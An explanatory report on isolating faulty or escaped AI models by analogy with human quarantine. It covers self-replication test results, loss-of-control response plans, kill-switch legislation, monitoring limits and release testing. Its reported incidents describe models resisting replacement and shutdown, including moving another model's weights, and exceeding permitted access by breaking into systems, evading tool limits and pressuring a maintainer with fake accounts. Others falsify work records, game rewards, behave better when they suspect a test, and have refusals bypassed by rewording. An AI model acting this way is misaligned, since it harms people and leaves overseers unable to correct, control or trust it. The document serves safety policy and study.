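According to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, open-weight models are particularly hard to safeguard. Users can cheaply remove a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests and switch off any filters around it. The developer can't patch weaknesses that people discover later, because it no longer hosts the weights.

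Developers therefore have to build in much of the protection before release. One way is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that this was effective for open-weight models of proteins, but that further training might undo it.

After a model is released, hosting sites can still remove its file and any derivative models they identify. This makes the model harder to find, but people keep the copies they already have. Removal probably works best when the fault harms the model's own users. A clinic that learns its diagnostic model is wrong wants to replace it, but someone who downloaded a model to plan an attack wants to keep it.

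Cloud companies can refuse to run a model they recognise, and can check who is renting their chips. These measures are a real obstacle for anyone who wants to run a trillion-parameter model and doesn't own 13 suitable chips, but a much smaller one if the model runs on a single chip. A cloud company may also have to inspect a customer's files to tell what they are running, which many customers would object to.

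Repairing exposed systems works no matter who has the model or how many copies exist. If a model is dangerous because it can find a weakness in hospital software, fixing that weakness protects the hospital from every copy. This is closer to vaccination than to quarantine. However, repairs take time, and software fixes can't protect people from some dangers, such as a new pathogen that a model helped to design.

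The AI Security Institute calls the time available for such work an "adaptation buffer", which runs from when defenders know about or expect a dangerous ability to when malicious people can easily use it. The buffer seems to be shrinking. In the institute's tests of hacking skills, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

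If the newer gap holds, an open-weight model with hacking skills like those of Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, would appear between October 2026 and January 2027. Withdrawing a closed model because of an ability that others will soon reproduce therefore only delays the spread of that ability, as the travel ban around Wuhan delayed the spread of COVID-19.

### Can a model copy and sustain itself?

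An escaped copy is more dangerous if it can make further copies without a person's help. In 2025 the AI Security Institute tested five leading models on skills needed for this and concluded that none posed a credible threat. The models succeeded at many of the separate tasks but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records success rates on simplified self-replication tasks rising from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. In the third quarter of 2025, the best models were still better at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, than at installing a copy and keeping access to the machine. The institute warns that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself or would try to.

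In 2026, Air and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation Palisade, tested the whole process, in which a model had to break into another computer and leave a working copy of a model there. The table shows some of their success rates, both for the runs in which the model agreed to try and for all runs.

| Model | Released | Success when it didn't refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
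| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 2026 | 33% | 27% |

Refusals more than halved GPT-5.4's rate, but they are poor protection because the researchers could often avoid them by describing the task differently. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B made a chain of three copies on different continents, each set up by the one before, with no human help after the first instruction.

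The test was much easier than the real world. Air and colleagues told the model which computer to attack, and set up that computer with one simple weakness, no other defences and suitable chips. The Claude and GPT models copied an open-weight model rather than themselves, because they had no access to their own weights.

The lack of defences is probably less reassuring now than it was in May 2026, when the paper appeared. Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into a real company's systems, though OpenAI reported no sign that they had copied any weights. Still, only a small fraction of internet servers have the necessary chips, and Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is finding such servers that a model can break into.

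This scarcity also determines the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new copies each copy produces. If one attempt in three succeeds, each copy has to find more than three suitable computers on average for R to exceed 1. Owners of AI chips can therefore keep R below 1 by securing those chips, even if nobody finds the existing copies. But unlike patients, the copies don't recover, so each can keep trying to spread for as long as it runs.

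By the end of 2025, the AI Security Institute had seen no model spontaneously try to copy itself. Fortune (2026) describes a later experiment in which models, without being told to, moved another model's weights to save it from being shut down.

### Plans for a model that nobody controls

Several researchers have planned for a model that is spreading and that no one can order to stop. In a study for the research organisation RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that the AI industry's safety frameworks set no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that governments track computing resources and that developers prepare fast, flexible containment measures and rehearse how to raise the alarm. They also warn that containment may fail if the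 model gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines three degrees of loss of control to separate ordinary failures from emergencies. Its researchers reviewed 130 works, extracted 12 scenarios and compared them by how severe the harm was and how hard it would be to interrupt. A "deviation" does too little harm to count as a national-level event in the United States. A "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. A "strict" loss of control ends in human extinction. A self-copying model that still depends on data centres would most likely be a bounded loss of control.

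Apollo advises limiting where organisations use a model, which tools it has and what it may do with them. For example, a model that writes reports about a power station doesn't need to be able to operate it. Most of these limits have to be in place before an escape, because a thief can give a stolen copy any tools. Limits on other organisations' systems still help afterwards, since the stolen copy has to get past them.

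*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan. It targets the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity that a model needs to operate. Like a cordon around a district, shutting down a network doesn't require knowing which of its computers hold the model. Gruetzemacher accepts that such indiscriminate disruption may be necessary, and sorts the measures into three classes by how much they shut down.

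| Class | What responders restrict | What other people lose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single data centre | Services that run there |
| 1 | Groups of data centres, parts of the network, autonomous robots | Digital services across a region or country, and possibly the supply chains that rely on them |
| 2 | Power and production over wide areas | Medical care, food and water, possibly for billions of people |

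The plan also distinguishes accidents from deliberate resistance. In an accident, such as trading agents driving one another into a spiral, disconnecting the systems ends the trouble. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for this, like the rules that halt a stock market when prices fall too fast. If a breaker fails, it should leave the systems disconnected. A model that resists control can adapt to a circuit breaker, so the response has to escalate in steps. More senior officials should approve each step, and nobody should relax one until they have confirmed that it worked.

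Shutting down the infrastructure contains the model but doesn't remove it. Dormant copies could start again when the power or the network returns, so Gruetzemacher wants responders to find and remove them before lifting the restrictions. The only sure alternative he offers is to leave some restrictions in place indefinitely. That would be a heavy burden, and a search through millions of devices would probably miss some copies.

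### Could anyone close the whole internet?

Cordoning off one data centre is straightforward if its operator cooperates. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, RAND scientist Vermeer (2025) considers the opposite extreme, in which a model has spread around the world and threatens human survival. Vermeer examines three measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice.

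One option is to damage electronics with electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space. Vermeer calculates that it would take about 150 explosions to cover a tenth of the world's land with pulses strong enough to do this. Even then, ordinary building materials might protect the computers inside, while the pulses could ruin the power grids that people need. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and strike back.

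A second option is to shut down the internet, which has no central switch. The companies that carry most long-distance traffic are spread over many countries. Twelve organisations, nine of them based in the United States, run the top level of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, but even if they shut it down, a capable model could use the addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the network would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, as well as many large companies' private connections. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and the main groups of cables might disrupt most traffic, but it would not stop copies from running where they already were.

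The travel ban around Wuhan had the same weakness, since thousands of people elsewhere in China already had the virus. An internet shutdown would also hinder the responders, who would have to organise the search for remaining copies without internet access. Maersk faced a smaller version of this problem when it needed to send out clean software while its network was down.

The third measure is to release other AI programs against the rogue model. Some would compete with it for computing power, and others would find and delete it. Vermeer thinks this is more likely to work than the other two measures but highly speculative. A program free and capable enough to hunt down the rogue model may itself be hard to control. Its advantage is that its owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue model would have to find chips wherever it could. Gruetzemacher would also consider such programs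 for containment, but thinks they would be more useful afterwards, for removing what is left of the rogue model.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable against a model that has already spread worldwide, and that this makes prevention more important. He left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, but expects them to work better when responders can identify specific targets. The two papers are therefore compatible. The smaller steps in Gruetzemacher's plan may well work early on, but the largest ones resemble measures that Vermeer doubts.

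Gruetzemacher peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper and builds on it, so their agreement about the overall approach is weaker evidence than agreement between fully independent authors would be.

### How much harm would a cordon do?

Gruetzemacher proposes that responders use a class of measures only when the incident is doing roughly as much damage as the measures would. This rule is a sensible start, but it doesn't account for the chance that the measures fail.

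Suppose a rogue model would do 100 units of harm, and shutting down a country's networks would do 20. If the shutdown is certain to stop the model, it is worthwhile when the threat is more than 20% likely to be real. If the shutdown has a 25% chance of working, the threat has to be more than 80% likely. If that chance is below 20%, the shutdown is never worthwhile, even if the threat is certain. Vermeer's doubts about whether the drastic options would work are therefore a reason to demand very strong evidence before using them, and perhaps to rule some out.

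Officials may also not know what they are responding to. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four crisis exercises that RAND ran in 2025. The 50 participants, about a third of them current or former government officials, played the US president's senior security advisers in a scenario where a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. They first had to respond without knowing who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

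Participants wanted to prepare for a military confrontation if China had launched the attack, but they wanted China's help to close networks quickly if an uncontrolled AI had done it. They could hardly do both, and several other countries might face the same dilemma about the United States.

Participants in all four exercises wanted to shut down the systems most at risk, but they didn't know which systems those were or whether the government could shut them down. They asked for targeted shutdown plans, backups for essential services and a channel for talking to China about rogue AI. In one exercise, they pointed out that the model might have compromised the ordinary telephone and internet connections they would use to coordinate. Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered.

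Exercises like these can't show how likely such an attack is, because the scenario assumes it. They are better evidence of what officials lack, such as a list of what to disconnect. Without that list, a government is left with only broad measures, which do the most harm to everyone else.

Preparation can reduce that harm. Gruetzemacher recommends stronger food and medicine supplies and spare power capacity, so that people can survive a shutdown and leaders are more willing to order one. Similarly, a good fallback reduces the harm from withdrawing a single model and makes that decision easier.

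### Are such plans hopeless or premature?

Some critics think no plan could stop a system far more intelligent than people. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, reply that even such a system would be limited by physics and computation. It could not run without electricity, for example, or guess a well-made encryption key by trying every possibility.

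This is a good answer to the claim that a superintelligent system could do anything. It doesn't show that people would build every safeguard correctly, and the system could also persuade or deceive someone who holds a key. Gruetzemacher treats persuasion as a remaining route of attack, but one less certain to work than exploiting a software flaw.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an Effective Altruism Forum post responding to RAND's work, adds that safeguards protecting infrastructure from a superintelligent system would also work if a person or government were directing it. Training a model to obey its owner doesn't help in that case.

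Another objection is that planning for a global shutdown is premature while large models still need more than a dozen scarce chips each, and that the money could go to preventing escapes instead. Vermeer himself complained to Vox that people present "wild options" as viable. However, Zhang and colleagues report that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, so at least one large government doesn't consider AI emergencies too speculative to plan for.

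The objection is stronger against some measures than others. Preparing nuclear explosions is unnecessary against a model that a cloud company could switch off. But capable models can run on less and less hardware, and in Air and colleagues' test a 27-billion-parameter model on one chip already matched GPT-5.4. Governments also can't arrange backup systems or a channel to China during a crisis. Gruetzemacher argues that circuit breakers are cheap enough to install now, but his framework includes little on how to detect an incident, confirm that it is real or coordinate between countries, and a circuit breaker can't work without detection.

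## Who decides that isolation begins, and when can it end?

A circuit breaker cuts a system off automatically, but most other forms of isolation need someone with the authority to order them and someone to decide when they can end. The law covers both decisions in some detail for people, whereas AI developers still make most of these decisions about models themselves, and there is no agreed test for ending a model's isolation.

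### Who may quarantine people?

National governments, not the World Health Organization, order quarantines. Under the International Health Regulations, WHO's director-general can declare an international emergency and recommend measures such as quarantine, but these recommendations expire after three months unless WHO renews them. A country may force an arriving traveller into quarantine if there is evidence of an imminent public health risk, but only to the extent needed to control that risk.

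In the United States, the states hold most of the power to quarantine people inside their borders. The federal government can detain people who arrive from abroad or travel between states, but only for diseases that the president has listed in an executive order. Officials need only a reasonable belief, based on specific facts, that the person has been exposed and may be carrying the disease. The CDC must review each detention order within 72 hours, after which the person can ask for a medical review. A court can also examine the detention.

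The Siracusa Principles, which a group of international lawyers drafted in 1984, set out when a state may limit human rights. A restriction must have a basis in law and a legitimate aim. It must also be necessary, proportionate to that aim, and no harsher than the available alternatives, and the state has to justify it. The principles aren't binding, but they are useful for judging cases like that of the nurse whom US officials put in a tent in New Jersey. Keeping her there didn't meet the principles if monitoring her at home would have protected the public equally well.

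The same test works for AI models if it protects the people who use them. It supports O'Brien and colleagues' proposal to require little evidence for mild steps and much more for a shutdown.

### Who decides for a model?

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their own work for safety reasons in the summer of 2026. Neither needed permission, and a developer can act within minutes. But leaving the decision to the developer is like letting a shipping company decide whether to quarantine its own ship. The company knows the ship best, but it also loses the most money from a delay.

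Governments have so far required developers to report incidents more often than to stop models.

| Rule | Status | Deadline for reporting an incident | Who can order a model offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Nobody, under this law |
| EU AI Act, with its voluntary Code of Practice | In force | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The European Commission can request a withdrawal or recall, and fine a company that refuses |
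| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in a House committee | 15 days | The US Secretary of Homeland Security |

These rules can treat the same event differently. If someone steals a model's weights, the European code gives the developer five days to report it. California's law covers the theft only if it leads to death or injury, and the copy could be anywhere by then.

Congress may also change what California can require. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would stop states from adding new incident-reporting duties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). One of its sponsors has since proposed keeping state laws that give people more protection.

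The June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's models shows what a government does without a law written for isolating AI systems. The Commerce Department considered the models dangerous in anyone's hands, but it used export controls, which govern who may receive a technology, and so it barred foreigners from them.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. At the end of November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. If it fails, it may have a better chance later, because House Democrats have elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post, starting in January.

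The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to a company that operates an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The company would have to be able to stop the model, cut off users' access, and suspend particular accounts or patterns of use.

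The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
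- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting access to its own weights without permission.

Only the second kind requires harm, so the government could act early in the others, but only after something has happened. In public health terms, the bill allows isolation after a failure but gives no clear power to quarantine a model on suspicion. Under the bill, the Secretary is to consider rules for milder steps, such as slowing a model down or moving users to an earlier version, when there is evidence of a "credible risk", but the emergency power has no such wording.

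Some supporters describe the bill more broadly. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors present it as a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", and one supporter praises it for letting the government act on a credible risk.

The bill probably addresses neither the Hugging Face attack nor the problem with Fable and Mythos, although its sponsors argue that it addresses both. Incidents count only if they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test, mostly with a prototype that OpenAI had never offered to anyone. A lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which OpenAI's agents had left, but the prototype would still not meet the revenue condition because it had earned nothing. With Fable, the government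 was worried about what users might do with the model, and researchers getting round a safeguard is probably not a covered incident either.

The fourth trigger, however, could cover quite minor events. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude using link-shortening services to get round limits on a tool, and submitting a form on a real website when it should not have. The cases had minimal impact, although some involved US government websites and Anthropic briefed the White House. Similar behaviour in a product might count as a loss of control under the bill, since that trigger requires no minimum level of harm. The main protection against overreaction is that any order must be proportionate.

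A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider an order within 48 hours, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary did not reply within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The penalty would be up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. For a company that only just meets the revenue condition, 25 days of $20 million penalties would equal a year's revenue from the system.

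The bill does little about copies that the company doesn't hold. It doesn't require anyone to recall downloaded weights or trace derivative models. It wouldn't cover a developer that only publishes weights, because that developer offers no hosted service, and it wouldn't cover someone who stole the weights. When updating the definitions each year, the Secretary would have to consider how developers release their weights, so later rules could reach further. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu bases the case for urgency on closed-weight models, the ones a kill switch can reach.

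### How long does it take to notice?

Isolation cannot begin until someone notices that something is wrong. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's computer system during a cybersecurity test, and Anthropic did not find out until August. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts in July and found three similar incidents, but that search missed some transcripts of tests with internet access.

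Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, so the model was in public use for about six months before anyone at the company knew of this incident. Reporting deadlines, such as a 15-day limit, would not have shortened the seven-month delay before discovery, because they start when the developer discovers the incident.

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The scan flagged more than two million transcripts for every incident, so a developer that stopped its model at every flag could hardly run it.

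Dismissing flags too easily is also a mistake. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that human reviewers sometimes treated its automated monitors' flags on flawed training tasks as false positives, and that the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

A developer can let weak evidence trigger only measures that disrupt little work. Suppose a developer runs ten million tasks, 100 of which involve a harmful action. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It flags 90 harmful runs and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. Ending every flagged run still makes sense because it loses only 0.1% of the work, but quarantining the model on a single alarm would be unreasonable.

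If a second monitor with the same accuracy checks the flagged runs, about 81 harmful and 10 harmless runs will still be flagged. Almost nine in ten of these alarms are real, which is a good reason to quarantine the model.

This works only if the two monitors make different mistakes. Both may read the model's written reasoning, which can mislead them in the same way. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

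The model had written that this person was simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) calls this motivated reasoning, because the mistakes in the model's arguments always favoured continuing the task. Anthropic had already found that its after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed similar behaviour in another incident, because the reasoning made the actions look acceptable.

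Detection may be getting harder. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that developers tightened containment after the summer's incidents, but their ability to detect a loss of control fell behind.

### Warning levels

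The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, borrowed a method from intelligence agencies to judge when scattered signs add up to a warning. Its *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists seven signs, including deception, avoiding shutdown and acquiring resources without permission, and sorts the evidence into levels. The last column of the table is a suggestion for how isolation could follow from each level, and is not part of the institute's framework.

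| Level | Evidence | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No signs | None |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests | Quarantine the model being tested and examine its relatives |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that point to the same sign | Limit the model's tools and autonomy |
| 3 | A consistent pattern across several products or uses | Withdraw it from high-risk uses |
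| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, concealment, or measurable harm | Withdraw it and lock the weights |
| 5 | Controls no longer work, and the harm is large | Shut down the infrastructure it runs on |

The July attack on Hugging Face is hard to place on this scale. It began in a controlled test with a model that had no customers, which suggests level 1. But agents broke into a real company, accessed resources without permission and falsified records of their work, which sounds like level 4. A developer that looked only at where the test began would underreact, so what the model reached is a better guide.

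The levels also describe the risk from AI in general, so they don't identify which model to isolate. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions, 25 of them with elements of both overreach and deception. That many cases would probably put the field at level 3 or above, but they would be a poor reason to withdraw a model involved in none of them.

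### What can replace the clock?

Contacts from the Hondius could leave quarantine after 42 days, but a fault in an AI model doesn't go away with time, so the developer needs some other reason to end the isolation.

The best first step is to find what caused the incident. Anthropic suspects that flawed training tasks, which a model can pass only or more easily by cheating, contributed to its incidents. To test this, it trained a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The model misbehaved less before this training.

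The experiment shows that bad training tasks can produce this kind of behaviour, but not that they caused the real incidents, and Anthropic presents them as only part of the explanation. A developer would have a much stronger case for release if it removed the suspected tasks, retrained the failed model and found that the fault was gone.

Next, the developer has to change the weights. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to game its training rewards. It went back to a checkpoint from three days earlier and changed the training tasks so that the model wouldn't learn the same habit again. OpenAI, by comparison, restarted its tests with the same model on 7 July, after repairing the service its agents had attacked.

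Then come tests. If a faulty model misbehaves in a share p of runs, the chance that n runs reveal nothing is (1 − p)^n. To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, a tester needs about

n ≈ 3/p.

For a model, the closest equivalent to an incubation period is measured in runs instead of days. Its length depends on how rare the fault is, which the tester usually doesn't know.

### Models that suspect a test

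The calculation fails if a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested. If it recognises 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those, the fault appears only a tenth as often, and the tester needs about ten times as many runs.

| How often the model misbehaves when it suspects nothing | Runs needed | Runs needed if it recognises 90% of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 49 |
| 7% | 42 | 427 |
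| 1% | 299 | About 3,000 |
| 0.3% | About 1,000 | About 10,000 |

If it recognises every test, no number of runs is enough.

The first column uses rates from AISI's October 2026 study. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 tried in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Opus 5 in 1%, and Mythos 5.1, a later version of Mythos 5, in 0.3%, while Opus 5.5 never tried.

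If Mythos 5.1 were in quarantine, a fall from 60% to 0.3% would not settle whether to release it. The newer Claude models suspected much more often that their behaviour was being tested, whereas Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in just 2% of runs, so the newer models may have behaved better only because they suspected a test. The researchers can't tell how much of the improvement is real, though all of it could be, since a model may both behave better and recognise tests more often.

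Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is, because it may do things it would otherwise avoid if it believes no real person is involved. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% is hard to interpret. The researchers still advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault, partly because Mythos 5 attacked a real person while writing that the person was simulated. In a quarantine, failing a test should therefore count for more than passing one.

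GPT-5.5 also never delivered malicious code, but for a different reason. When it stopped short, its written reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, as Mythos 5's did. Those obstacles might disappear with a more capable model or an easier target, so testers need to know why a model passed as well as how often.

Asking the model about its behaviour is no substitute for testing what it does. The researchers restarted Mythos 5 from a summary of the original incident and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the person was real and not part of the exercise. The model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked every time they let it continue the task. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs.

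Replaying a real incident like this is probably the most relevant test for a model in isolation, because it recreates the situation in which the model failed. But the test may not stay useful for long. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it suspected a simulation too often for them to trust the results.

### Returning in stages

Since tests can mislead, the last step is to return the model to use gradually while people monitor it. Suppose a service handles 100,000 tasks a day and the fault would appear in one task in 10,000. By the formula above, the developer needs to monitor about 30,000 tasks. If the developer sends 1% of the work to the returning model, monitoring takes 30 days. At 10% it takes three days, but the model does ten times as much work each day before anyone knows whether it is safe.

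A staged return therefore brings back a waiting period, whose length depends on how much work the model does. If monitors catch only half of the failures, the period doubles. Real work is also harder for the model to mistake for a test, so it provides better evidence than more simulations would.

Anthropic resumed its own paused work in stages in August 2026. It restarted its internal hacking tests once it had a monitor that could block an action and end the task, and stronger isolation for the riskiest tests. Outside testers could restart after adopting new practices, such as checking that a task is solvable and stating clearly what is out of bounds. Most reinforcement learning resumed after several weeks, but some high-risk training tasks stayed paused until staff could review them by hand.

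These conditions are more useful than a date, but Anthropic both set them and decided when it had met them. It has asked METR for an independent review, under an agreement that Anthropic says will initially run for eight weeks. For a model that has failed badly, it would be reasonable to make a review like this a condition of release from isolation, instead of receiving it after work has resumed.

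The AI Kill Switch Act has no procedure for ending an order. A company that needed three months to repair its model would have missed both the 48-hour deadline for asking the Secretary to reconsider and the 60-day deadline for going to court. It could still ask for permission to restart, but the Secretary would have no deadline for answering and no standard to apply.

One solution, drawn from the International Health Regulations, is to let restrictions expire unless someone renews them. That would be risky for a model, because the fault would still be there on the expiry date. Regular compulsory reviews, like the 72-hour review of a US quarantine order, would suit models better. The government would have to justify the restriction again at each review, but the model would not be released by default.

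### Keep, lock or delete the weights?

Deleting the weights ends the isolation permanently if no other copies exist. Nobody can then steal them from the developer or start the model by mistake. Deletion also destroys evidence, because nobody can replay an incident the way AISI did with Mythos 5.

Deletion can also make escaped copies harder to deal with. The most reliable methods for finding a model's descendants compare their weights with the original's, which a developer can't do after deleting the original. If a thief already has the weights, deleting the developer's copies leaves the thief with the only copy, and defenders can no longer study what the model can do.

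The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company under an emergency order to preserve the model's weights and records of what it did, though it doesn't specify for how long.

The longer a developer keeps the weights, and the more copies it keeps, the greater the risk of theft. If each copy has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of a theft within ten years is about 10% for one copy and about 26% for three copies stored in separate places. A developer should keep very few copies, encrypted and offline, and could divide the key so that several people have to agree before anyone can open them.

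Governments have faced a similar choice over smallpox. After the disease was eradicated, laboratories destroyed or handed over their samples until only two authorised sites, in the United States and Russia, still held the virus. The World Health Assembly has repeatedly put off destroying those stocks, partly so that scientists can keep developing tests, drugs and vaccines.

For most faulty models, the case for locking away the weights instead of deleting them is stronger than the case for keeping the virus. Once open-weight models have caught up with a closed model, a thief gains little from stealing it, but investigators can still learn from it for years. Deletion makes more sense for a model with a rare and extremely dangerous ability, such as designing pathogens, if its developer can't store it securely.

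In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of models it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included that some users value a particular model, that researchers can learn from old ones, and that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally, although Anthropic is uncertain about this.

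The other reason for the promise is directly relevant to quarantine. In some tests, Claude models had behaved badly to avoid being replaced, especially when they had no acceptable way to object. If a model learns in training that withdrawal doesn't mean deletion, it may have less reason to resist being withdrawn. This is plausible but largely untested, and it depends on the model believing the promise.

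Anthropic's commitment to preserve the weights doesn't require it to keep a model in service, so a long quarantine wouldn't break the commitment. An order to destroy a released model would conflict with it, and Anthropic would then have to choose which to follow.
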